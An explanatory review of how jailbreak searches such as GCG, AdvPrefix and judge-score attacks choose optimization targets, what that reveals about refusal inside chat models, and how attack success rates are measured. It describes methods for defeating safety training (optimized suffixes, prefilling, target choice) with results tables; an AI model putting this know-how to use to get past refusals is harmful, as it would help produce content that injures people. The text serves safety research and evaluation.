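# What jailbreak optimization targets reveal about how refusal works inside language models

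## How chat models refuse and what a jailbreak target is

Chat models such as ChatGPT answer most requests but decline some, such as requests for help with crime or violence. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to answer a request it would otherwise decline. People write jailbreaks by hand, and researchers also write programs that search for them by raising or lowering a measurable quantity, called the optimization target. The goal is a full harmful answer, but that is slow and awkward to measure, so many programs use a proxy target that is easier to measure. A common proxy is the probability that the model's answer begins with an affirmative prefix, a compliant phrase such as "Sure, here is". A full answer follows this prefix only some of the time, and comparing the cases where it does with those where it doesn't provides evidence about how refusal works inside the model.

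### Producing text one token at a time

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A separate program picks one, either the most likely or a random draw, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each new token therefore depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output. If the reply starts with "I cannot", the model is continuing a refusal that has already begun, and if it starts with "Sure", an answer.

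The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of hundreds of small numbers become unmanageably tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead. For a request x and an answer y of n tokens, the log-likelihood is

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The closer the log-likelihood is to zero, the more likely the answer. One improbable token can dominate the sum. If "Sure" has a probability of 1 in 10,000 after some request, it contributes about −9.2, while a following token with a probability of one half contributes only −0.7. A search may therefore raise the log-likelihood of "Sure, here is" mostly by making the first word more probable.

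### How a base model comes to refuse

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a harmful request, it may continue with plausible text, which may be the harmful answer. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further, without changing its architecture. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early example, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which differed from its base model GPT-3 only in its fine-tuning on human data.

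Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how this was done for a family of chat models that many refusal experiments use. Annotators first wrote risky prompts and safe responses to them, and the developers trained the model to imitate those responses. After a few thousand demonstrations, the developers switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators picked the safest of several responses, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the chat model was trained to produce responses that the second model scored highly. The developers also generated safer responses by adding an instruction to be safe before the prompt, then trained the model to give those responses without the instruction. An early version of the model wrote a scam email when asked, while a later version began its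 response with "I cannot fulfill your request" and explained why.

Safety examples make up a small share of the training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the full training data for a recent family of open models. In the first fine-tuning stage of their smaller reasoning model, about 4% of the prompts concern safety (about 90,000 of 2.27 million).

Refusals from this training are often formulaic. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a version of Google's Gemma 7B opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. An attacker who wants to avoid a refusal can therefore start by trying to change the response's opening words.

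Newer models can behave less uniformly. OpenAI used to train its models either to comply in full or to refuse outright, but it changed the method for GPT-5, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The reward is now the finished answer's helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, so an unsafe answer gets no reward, while a partial answer or a refusal that offers alternatives can get a substantial one. A model trained this way can open helpfully and still withhold the dangerous details, so its first words should reveal less about the rest of the answer than Llama 2's do. Most of what researchers know about the internals of refusal comes from the older kind of model.

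### From a request to the first answer token

A harmless exchange shows where in the model's computation the first word of a reply comes from. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked the chat version of Gemma 7B to list three benefits of yoga for physical health, and its answer began "Sure, here are the benefits of yoga on physical health".

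Chat software wraps each request in a template before passing it to the model. Gemma's template puts a marker before the request to open the user's turn. After the request, it adds a marker that closes the turn, a line break, a marker that opens a new turn, the word "model" and another line break. The fixed tokens between the request and the answer are the template tokens. They are the same whether the request is harmless or harmful.

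The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Gemma 7B. Each layer reads the vector at every position and adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer writes there stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. A layer makes two additions:

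new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The MLP, a small neural network, works on each position separately. Attention moves information only from earlier positions to later ones. The line break at the end of the template contains nothing about yoga, so attention has to bring information about the request to that position before the model can answer sensibly.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at that final line break into probabilities for the next token. Arditi and colleagues always chose the most likely token, which here was "Sure". The software appended it to the text, and the model ran again to produce the comma.

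A harmful request goes through the same steps but ends in different probabilities. In Gemma 2B, a smaller related model, refusals generally begin with the token "I". Arditi and colleagues could therefore estimate the chance of refusal without generating an answer, by adding up the probabilities of typical refusal openers at the last template token. The estimate separated harmful from harmless requests well for this model, so some information about the request has reached the end of the template before the answer starts. The outcome may not be fixed by then, because the model recomputes its probabilities at each later token and could still switch to a refusal.

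Models that write out their reasoning before answering complicate this picture, because the first word of the visible answer follows a long text that may already discuss refusing. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) altered the internal vectors of one such model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, to push it towards compliance. They reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the written reasoning fixed and 70% when they removed the reasoning, so in that model the text itself helps sustain refusals.

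### Why an automated search needs a number

Hand-written jailbreaks use devices such as role play or a false premise. An automated search instead changes the prompt in small steps and keeps the changes that help. It often produces an optimized suffix, a string at the end of the request that need not mean anything to a human reader. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. For 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, Arditi and colleagues report the percentage that drew an answer HarmBench's classifier counted as harmful.

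| Chat model | No jailbreak | Hand-written templates | One GCG suffix for many requests | A GCG suffix for each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 20.0 | 34.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 28.4 | 73.3 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 31.5 | 75.5 | 83.5 |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle columns, since neither method tailors its prompts to individual requests. Search outperforms hand-written prompts on all four models. But the hand-written prompts came from one public collection, and a skilled person working on Llama 2 in particular might well have done better.

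A person can read a refusal and guess what to try next, but a program that tests thousands of small edits has no way to rank them if they all lead to refusals and every refusal scores zero. The probability of "Sure, here is" shows which edits help because it changes slightly with almost every edit, even while the model still refuses. Qi and colleagues note that researchers have found this probability easy and efficient to optimize.

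The drawback is that the number measures something other than success. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) states this formally. The attacker has no access to the true scoring function, so it maximizes its own, which scores some answers as successes that the true function scores as failures. The paper's proposed defence deliberately produces such answers to mislead the search. Mismatches also arise without any defence. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) reports that searches that target "Sure, here is" often end in incomplete or unrealistic answers. Two other targets cover more of the answer. A harmful corpus target is the total probability of a fixed set of harmful texts, and a judge score target is the average harmfulness that a second model assigns to answers sampled from the model under attack.

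### Counting successes

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an answer counted as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call whatever decides which answers count the judge. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry", or another language model.

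A judge that looks for refusal phrases can count a response as compliance when the model didn't provide what the user asked for, and as a refusal when it did. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of Llama 3 70B to suppress refusal, then asked it for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat. The model replied that it was happy to help, then explained that no such evidence exists. A similarly edited Qwen model opened with a stock refusal, then outlined what the user had asked for.

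Judge models read the whole answer, but they err too, and their errors bias the rate. If α is the true share of harmful answers, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

where the true positive rate is the share of harmful answers that the judge counts and the false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it counts by mistake. In their example, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right on 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates still come out at 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judging methods and found large differences in how well they agreed with human labels, even among methods that ran on the same underlying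 model.

The number of attempts matters at least as much. A request that has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. One earlier paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 89% was based on the best of 392 answers per request and the 31% on a single answer. They also sampled 50 answers to each of 160 prompts from Llama 2 7B Chat, using no jailbreak and a setting that makes the output very random. When they counted a prompt as a success if any answer passed, the success rate was 83%. Many of those prompts were hardly harmful (one asked for tips on adult dating apps), so the figure is weak evidence about the model's safety. But it shows that a success rate can't be interpreted without knowing how successes were counted.

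### What a compliant opening could mean

Suppose a search optimizes a suffix only to make "Sure, here is" very likely after a harmful request, and the model then writes out the full answer. One explanation is that the model's refusal depended on how the answer opened, and nothing later could bring it back. Another is that the suffix changed how the model represents the request, and the compliant opening is a by-product of that change. The second explanation is possible because the suffix stays in the prompt and every later token depends on it too.

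Prefilling helps distinguish the two readings. The experimenter writes the first tokens of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, and Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic offered the feature to users of its Claude models. Prefilling changes the opening but not the prompt, so if the model goes on to give the full answer, the opening was enough to produce it.

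If the model opens with "Sure" and then declines, either something that operates after the opening can still produce a refusal, or the search has found a prompt after which "Sure" no longer signals compliance, just as "happy to help" didn't in the flat-Earth reply. We can't tell which from the opening alone. The central question is therefore whether refusal comes from the first few tokens of the answer, the model's reading of the request before the answer starts, or a process that continues throughout the answer.

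Several kinds of evidence can help explain how refusal works. Attacking the same model with different targets can show how often a compliant opening leads to a harmful answer. Searches that raise the probability of a fixed harmful corpus can show whether a target that extends past the opening finds weaknesses that an affirmative prefix misses. Comparing a chat model with its base model token by token can show at which positions safety training changed the probabilities, and whether the changes are mainly at the start. Editing the residual stream can show which internal signals cause refusal rather than merely accompany it. Measurements during a jailbreak can show whether the prompt has changed the model's representation of harm or only its tendency to refuse. Training a model to stop partway through a harmful answer can show whether doing so defeats attacks that rely on the opening.

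## What the three kinds of target measure

A search ranks prompts by its optimization target, so its results depend on how closely that target tracks the probability of a harmful answer. Much of this relationship can be worked out from the targets' definitions, without experiments. The definitions show when a target can improve without harmful answers becoming more likely, and what such a mismatch can reveal about refusal.

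### The ideal target

Let x stand for the whole prompt, including any suffix that a search has added, and let H be the set of all answers that would count as harmful for the request. The model gives each of these answers some probability, however small. The ideal target is their sum:

P(harmful | x) = Σ p(y | x), over every answer y in H

Zhu and colleagues call this the oracle objective. It includes every harmful answer, whatever its wording, and nothing else.

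Nobody can compute the exact probability that a model will give a harmful answer to a prompt, because there are too many possible answers. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁴⁷ texts of 100 tokens, and someone would have to decide which of them are harmful. The share of harmful answers in a large random sample gives an estimate, but sampling is slow. While every sampled answer is still a refusal, the estimate is zero for every prompt, so a search can't rank them.

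### One affirmative prefix

The affirmative prefix began as a trick in hand-written jailbreaks. *Jailbroken* (2023) describes prefix injection, in which the prompt tells the model to start its answer with a harmless-looking phrase. The model complies, the paper suggests, because its training penalized it for refusing harmless instructions. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, made the phrase a target for their GCG search. The search minimizes

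L(x) = −log p(prefix | x)

where the prefix is "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. Minimizing L is the same as maximizing the log-likelihood of those few tokens.

Zou and colleagues considered targeting a complete harmful text instead, but decided against it because a request has many suitable answers, some likelier than the chosen one, and because a text about one request doesn't help find a suffix that works for many. They also considered targeting only the first token. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), a study of models that accept images, found that this was often enough. With text prompts, however, targeting only the first token risks producing a suffix that overrides the request. For example, a suffix that tells the model to forget the question and tell a joke also makes "Sure" more likely. Restating the request in the target prefix keeps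 the opening on topic.

The target leaves the rest of the answer open. Zou and colleagues reasoned that if a model is in a "state" where the compliant opening is its likeliest reply, it will probably continue with the harmful answer. That is a hypothesis about the model, and nothing in the formula guarantees it. The probability of a prefix is the total probability of all answers that start with it:

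p(prefix | x) = Σ p(prefix + continuation | x), over every possible continuation

This sum includes full harmful answers, but also late refusals, jokes and answers that stop after one line. Zhu and colleagues therefore call the prefix target misspecified, meaning that a search can score better on it by making answers the attacker doesn't want more likely. In one of their examples, a user asks how to plant a bomb on a plane, and the model opens with the compliant phrase but then gives advice on planting seeds.

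They also call the target overconstrained, because it requires wording that the model may rarely use. Llama 3 tends to start its answers with "Here" rather than "Sure", so a search for "Sure" has to change the model's style as well as whether it answers. A complete fixed answer would be even more constraining, since a prefix leaves the continuation free.

The formula remains in use as a simplification. *Snare* (2026), which proposes a defence against suffix searches, uses the same loss to analyse attacks but states that real attackers may do something else. It argues that all jailbreaks exploit inputs that make harmful completions highly likely. That describes the ideal target well, but the paper's example of a harmful completion is a "Sure, here is" opening, which can be very likely even when a full harmful answer is not.

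### A fixed harmful corpus

A harmful corpus target replaces the opening with complete texts. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, used 66 derogatory sentences and searched mainly for images, which they gave to chat models that accept pictures as well as text. They also ran a version that searched for text. For a corpus of m texts, the search minimizes

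L(x) = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x) + … + log p(yₘ | x)]

During the search, x contains only the image or string being optimized. The researchers add a harmful request afterwards, so the target doesn't measure the chance that the model will answer any particular request. They took the idea from prompt tuning, in which searching for the right input achieves much of what retraining the model would. The corpus contains examples of a "jailbroken mode", and the researchers hope that an input that makes these sentences likely will also make the model comply with unrelated requests.

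The corpus target counts every token of the harmful text, so a compliant opening followed by harmless text scores nothing. This makes it less prone to the misspecification that affects a prefix target. However, it is more constrained, because a model could give thousands of harmful answers without producing any of the chosen sentences.

The "total" is also a sum of logarithms, whereas the ideal target adds the probabilities themselves. The two sums can rank prompts differently because a sum of logarithms heavily penalizes a prompt for any text that remains very unlikely, even though a jailbreak needs only one harmful answer to be likely. For example, suppose a corpus has two texts, and one prompt gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.0001 while another gives each 0.01. The first prompt produces one of the texts about 40% of the time and the second only 2%. But the sum of natural logarithms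 is −10.1 for the first prompt and −9.2 for the second, so the search keeps the second.

### The average judge score

A judge score target doesn't fix any text in advance. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, define it as the expected score of the model's answer:

S(x) = Σ p(y | x) × score(y), over every possible answer y

Here score(y) is a number from 0 to 1 that a judge model gives to answer y, and S(x) is the average score over an unlimited number of sampled answers. If the judge gave 1 to every harmful answer and 0 to every other, S(x) would equal the ideal target, P(harmful | x). The two are also equal if the judge gives intermediate scores but is well calibrated, meaning that score(y) equals the probability that y is harmful.

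In practice a program can sample only a few answers at each step. Geisler and colleagues did not draw all of theirs at random, so their search followed an approximation of S(x). Their judge's scores were also nearly always close to 0 or 1, so they provided little guidance for the search while every answer was still harmless.

The prefix target is a special case of the judge target. If a judge gives 1 to any answer that starts with "Sure, here is" and 0 to all others, its expected score is exactly p(prefix | x). Such a judge would accept the gardening advice and reject a harmful answer that starts with "Here". Geisler and colleagues reach the same conclusion by looking at sampling. Their method becomes the ordinary prefix search if the only answer it considers is the affirmative one, with a score of 1. They call this a biased estimate of the judge target because the answer comes from the experimenter,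 not the model, and so doesn't show what the model would write.

### When a better value means a stronger attack

Geisler and colleagues' main objection to the prefix target is that it is not consistent. They take the term from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences against inputs designed to fool a classifier. A target is consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. For jailbreaks, whenever prompt x₁ has a better value than prompt x₂, P(harmful | x₁) must be higher than P(harmful | x₂).

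Inconsistency is a different problem from a target that is hard to optimize. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a perfect optimizer can find the best possible value of an inconsistent target and still produce a failed attack. Geisler and colleagues show a case close to this, in which a suffix made Google's Gemma 1.1 7B start with the target phrase more than 60% of the time, but the model completed the answer harmlessly. The search had succeeded in optimizing the target, so the failure is little evidence of whether some other prompt would have worked.

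Whether a judge score target is consistent depends on the judge's errors, which bias it in the same way as they bias a measured success rate. With α again as the true share of harmful answers, the formula for the expected measured rate rearranges to

false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × α

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the bias with a judge that wrongly flags 30% of negative cases and misses 10% of positive ones. The expression then becomes 0.3 + 0.6α, so a prompt that never produces a harmful answer scores 0.30 and one that always does scores 0.90. The scores still rank prompts correctly, even though most of them are wrong. Constant errors therefore leave the target consistent as long as the judge does better than chance, meaning that its true positive rate is higher than its false positive rate.

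A judge's error rates can vary with the answers it marks, though. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the difference between the two rates for Mistral Large as it marked answers to biology exam questions. This difference is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. It was 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another, and the lower figure was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Mistral Large was checking correctness rather than harm, but a jailbreak search faces the same difficulty because it keeps changing the answers the judge reads.

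Suppose a judge always catches 90% of harmful answers. With one prompt, 40% of the answers are harmful and the judge wrongly flags 30% of the rest, for a score of 0.54. With another, only 10% are harmful, but the harmless ones look so suspicious that the judge flags 60% of them, for a score of 0.63. The search keeps the second prompt because it scores higher. Real judges also flag harmless answers. All three public judges that Zhu and colleagues tried marked the gardening advice as unsafe.

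*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against human labels for more than 6,000 answers from attacked models and found that the judges often did little better than chance. One test measured how often a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.50. JailJudge got 0.64 on answers to suffixes from the ordinary prefix search and 0.48 on answers to suffixes from Geisler and colleagues' search. We would expect this gap if searching on a judge's score selects answers that judges score wrongly, although the comparison covers only one judge and one model. The human labellers also saw only answers that another judge had already flagged. Judges would do better on a sample that included plain refusals, but flagged answers are the ones that guide a search.

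An LLM judge also applies its own standard of harm. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges different definitions of safety and found that the judges seldom changed their verdicts when a definition conflicted with their existing standard. Someone who writes a new definition into the judge's instructions may therefore still be optimizing for the judge's existing standard.

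### Splitting success by how the answer opens

A simple identity connects these targets to the question of where refusal happens. Call the first few tokens of an answer its opening, o, and the rest its continuation, c. Every answer has exactly one opening, and the model writes it first, so

p(y | x) = p(o | x) × p(c | x, o)

Now take the sum that defines the ideal target and group the harmful answers by opening. Within each group p(o | x) is the same, and the probabilities of the harmful continuations add up to the chance of harm after that opening. The result is

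P(harmful | x) = Σ p(o | x) × P(harmful | x, o), over every opening o

This holds for any model and prompt, with no assumption about how refusal works. The prefix target measures only one part, the probability of a single opening. It leaves out the chance of harm after that opening and everything that happens after other openings, including apparent refusals. Geisler and colleagues saw models refuse in their first sentences and then provide the answer.

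An invented example shows how much this can matter.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the prefix | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance of harm after the prefix | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Probability of all other openings | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Chance of harm after other openings | 0 | 0.30 |
| Total probability of a harmful answer | 0.045 | 0.32 |

Prompt A is nine times as likely as B to produce the target prefix, but B is about seven times as likely to produce a harmful answer (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.32). A stronger search wouldn't close the gap, because even raising A's prefix probability to 1 would bring its total probability of a harmful answer to only 0.05. A judge score target with an accurate judge would rank B higher, because it measures that total.

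Now suppose the model almost never turns back, so any compliant opening leads to harm 98% of the time, and a refusal never leads to harm. Prompt A's total rises to at least 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.88. If 30% of B's other openings are compliant, B's total is (0.10 + 0.27) × 0.98, or about 0.36. A now scores higher than B on both the prefix target and the ideal target.

Limits on the total show why. Write π for the probability of the prefix and h for the chance of harm after it. Other openings can contribute anything from nothing to their whole probability, 1 − π, so

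πh ≤ P(harmful | x) ≤ πh + (1 − π)

When π is 0.90 and h is 0.98, the total must lie between 0.88 and 0.98. If π stays at 0.90 but h is 0.05, the total must lie between 0.045 and 0.145. As a search pushes π towards 1, the total approaches h. An affirmative prefix is therefore a good proxy target on a model where h is close to 1, and a poor one where h is low.

Even with h close to 1, the two rankings agree only if the prefix becomes more likely whenever compliant openings in general do. A prompt that makes the model start with "Here" 95% of the time would be a very effective jailbreak, but it would score badly on a target that measures the probability of "Sure". This is the overconstraint problem again, and it doesn't depend on how well the model can refuse late in an answer.

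Shallow and deep safety training differ in h, the chance of harm after a compliant opening. Shallow training makes compliant openings rare but leaves h high, so a search that gets the opening usually gets the rest. Deep training also lowers h, so a search can reach its proxy target and still fail to get harmful answers. The size of the gap between how often a search gets the opening and how often it gets a harmful answer is evidence about depth, but h also depends on the prompt x. A suffix that changes how the model represents the request could raise h, even on a model that would have stopped after the same opening if an experimenter had only prefilled it.

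### Other causes of the gap

A low h can have causes other than safety training. The suffix may have changed the subject, as in the joke example, so that the model answers a different, harmless request. The model may also lack the knowledge to give a useful answer. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* describes a model under attack that gave poor advice on getting away with a crime, and attributes this to the model's lack of competence.

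Jailbreaks can also damage answers that the model is able to give. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, tested this with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse biology and mathematics questions, for example by fine-tuning them on refusals, and then applied eight kinds of jailbreak. They recorded how often the model did anything other than refuse, and how often it was right when it didn't refuse. Multiplying the two gives the chance of a correct answer, much as the identity above multiplies the chance of an opening by the chance of harm after it. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

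tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ original accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost under a jailbreak, so a fall from 90% to 60% is a tax of one third. On mathematics, all the jailbreaks got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. Other jailbreaks barely lowered accuracy, which shows that the models had kept their ability and that particular prompts were interfering with it. An experimenter who looked only at failed answers could mistake that interference for a late refusal. The problem should be smaller in stronger models, since *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found an average loss of 33.1% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for its more capable Opus 4.6.

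Incomplete answers are the hardest to interpret. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the model restates the request after "Sure, here is" and then stops. It may have stopped because safety training taught it to end a harmful answer early, or because the suffix disrupted its output. A researcher could test this by giving the same prompt and opening to a version of the model without safety training. If that version also stops, safety training is probably not the reason. If it writes the full answer, the low h is much better evidence of deep safety training.

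## Experiments that compare affirmative prefixes with judge scores

Two groups tested how much the target matters by keeping a search method fixed and changing what it maximized. Zhu and colleagues, who developed AdvPrefix, replaced "Sure, here is" with compliant openings suited to each model. Geisler and colleagues used a judge score instead of an opening. Both changes made attacks on the same models much more successful, so resistance to the standard prefix is weak evidence that a model is safe. The failed attempts also showed that models that resisted the standard prefix about equally well did so in different ways.

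### How searches for the standard prefix fail

Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with the standard prefix against four chat models, using 50 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection, and labelled 800 responses by hand. On each model, about 90% of the attempts failed. They sorted the failures into three kinds. In a direct refusal, the model declines from the start. An incomplete answer begins as asked, then stops or turns into a disclaimer. An unfaithful answer can be long and fluent but doesn't do what the user asked, as when a model turned a dangerous request into a guide to a video game.

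The table breaks down the answers in their main experiment, in percent. They scored the answers with a judge model they built, which agreed with human labels on 92% of answers on average. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of harmful answers among those that were not direct refusals.

| Chat model | Target opening | Harmful | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful | Harmful share of non-refusals |
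|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Standard | 13.0 | 72.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 47 |
| Llama 2 7B | Model-specific | 24.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 80 |
| Llama 3 8B | Standard | 12.8 | 45.6 | 22.1 | 19.5 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Model-specific | 54.6 | 23.7 | 4.1 | 17.5 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 16.8 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 18.1 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Model-specific | 45.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 33.0 | 55 |
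| Gemma 2 9B | Standard | 11.2 | 4.0 | 17.0 | 67.8 | 12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Model-specific | 42.0 | 17.0 | 6.0 | 35.0 | 51 |

With the standard prefix, the success rate varied by less than six percentage points across the models. But Llama 2, the oldest, refused outright in 72% of cases, while Gemma 2 refused in 4% and usually gave an off-topic answer instead. The two Llama 3 models refused at rates between these two, and about a fifth of their answers were incomplete.

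The last column is a rough estimate of h, the chance that an answer is harmful after a compliant opening. It is rough because an answer that isn't a refusal may not open with the target's words. With the standard prefix, almost half of Llama 2's non-refusals were harmful, compared with only about one in eight of Gemma 2's. Getting the model to open compliantly was therefore most of the difficulty on Llama 2 but very little of it on Gemma 2.

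A longer suffix let the search get closer to its target, as measured by the final loss. On Llama 3, direct refusals fell from 46% to 37%, but harmful answers rose only from 13% to 16%. On Gemma 2, harmful answers fell slightly, from 11% to 10%. Only Llama 2 became much easier to attack, with harmful answers doubling to 26%. The share of non-refusals that were harmful hardly changed on any of the four models (from 47% to 52% on Llama 2, for example, and from 24% to 26% on Llama 3). The better search reduced refusals, as its target implies, but left the rest of the answer about as safe as before.

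Later failures were still common when Zhu and colleagues prefilled the standard opening, which requires no suffix. The suffix may have caused some failures by confusing the model, but it can't explain all of them.

Some of the incomplete answers are late refusals. In one example, the model writes a title for the requested guide, says it can't provide such a guide, and ends its answer. But the same category includes answers that stop without refusing. We therefore can't tell from the table how often models started to comply and then refused, and the unfaithful answers are just as ambiguous.

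### What a different opening changes

When the search targeted one model-specific opening, success on Llama 3 rose from 13% to 55%, or from 16% to 70% with the longer suffix. The abstract of the NeurIPS version gives a larger rise, from 14% to 80%, but for a different set-up in which the search writes the whole prompt instead of adding a suffix to the request.

A prompt written from scratch does not have to contain the harmful request. With the standard prefix, such prompts eliminated direct refusals on Llama 2, but 58% of the answers were unfaithful, as were 82% on Gemma 2. A model that never saw the request may have answered a different one, so its answer is weak evidence about its safety training. The suffix results are easier to interpret because the request stays in the prompt.

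The size of the improvement also depended on the model and the search method. With AutoDAN, another search method, the new openings raised success from 5% to 78% on Llama 3 but only from 51% to 60% on Llama 3.1, where the standard prefix already worked about half the time.

A new opening could help an attack because the model is more likely to write it or because the model is more likely to follow it with harmful content. Zhu and colleagues tested how much style matters by dropping "Sure" and targeting "Here is", Llama 3's more usual opening. The search reached a lower loss, meaning the opening was easier to elicit, but attack success stayed the same or improved slightly.

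The model-specific openings had a larger effect because they also changed the text that followed. On Llama 3, the share of non-refusals that were harmful rose from 24% to 72%. On Gemma 2, harmful answers almost quadrupled even though direct refusals rose from 4% to 17%, so judging the attack by refusals alone would have made it look less effective.

Zhu and colleagues think these models learned to stop only after certain openings. A safety-trained model almost never starts a harmful answer by itself, so developers who want to teach it to stop partway must write the harmful openings for it. The model may then learn to stop after openings like those but continue after others. This explanation fits the results, but the evidence comes from attacks rather than from the models' training data. Another possible explanation is that the new openings commit the model more firmly to a particular answer,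 which would raise h even in a model that had never encountered the standard phrase in safety training.

### What a judge score finds

Geisler and colleagues changed the optimization target in two search methods, GCG and projected gradient descent (PGD), and kept their other settings mostly the same. They attacked five chat models with 200 requests from HarmBench. Each model generated one answer per request by always choosing the most likely next token, and HarmBench's classifier judged whether the answer was harmful. The table gives the percentage of requests whose answers the classifier judged harmful.

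| Chat model | GCG, prefix | GCG, judge score | PGD, prefix | PGD, judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

Optimizing for the judge score worked better than optimizing for the prefix in all ten comparisons. With GCG, it roughly doubled the success rate on Llama 3. On Vicuna, the prefix target already succeeded 86% of the time, so compliant openings must usually have led to harmful answers. That left little room for improvement from a target that also covers the rest of the answer.

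Most of these differences are too large to be due to chance. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that 75 successes in 150 prompts are compatible with a true rate from 42% to 58%. The range is slightly narrower with 200 prompts, so the five-point gain for PGD on Llama 2 could easily be noise, but the 38-point gain for GCG on Llama 3 could not.

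In one run on Llama 3, the standard prefix became more likely over the first steps. Once the model's most likely answer was harmful, the prefix became less likely, while harmful answers became more common among random samples. A search for the prefix would have scored these later prompts as worse. This is a single example, but it shows that the prefix target can be inconsistent with success in practice too.

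Each GCG step took between two and about ten times as long with a judge score as with an affirmative prefix, so the prefix search could run more steps in the same time. The judge score still did better on Llama 3 for the same total running time over most of the range that Geisler and colleagues tested.

They also attacked a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Over all 200 requests, the judge score raised success from 2% to 23%. Their abstract reports a rise from 2% to 50%, but the 50% covers only requests for which an attack on the undefended model had already succeeded, and the search used the harmful answers from those attacks as a starting point.

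They also tested their target in combination with the openings from AdvPrefix. Readers can use the percentages below to separate the effect of the opening from that of the judge score.

| Target | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prefix | 35 | 2 |
| Model-specific prefix | 70 | 14 |
| Judge score, with the standard prefix as a starting point | 73 | 23 |
| Judge score, with the model-specific prefix as a starting point | 81 | 48 |

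On the ordinary Llama 3, targeting a different opening worked almost as well as targeting the judge score (70% against 73%). A search could therefore get most of the improvement by targeting only the opening, as long as it avoided the standard one. This also confirms the main AdvPrefix result in another group's experiments, which used different requests.

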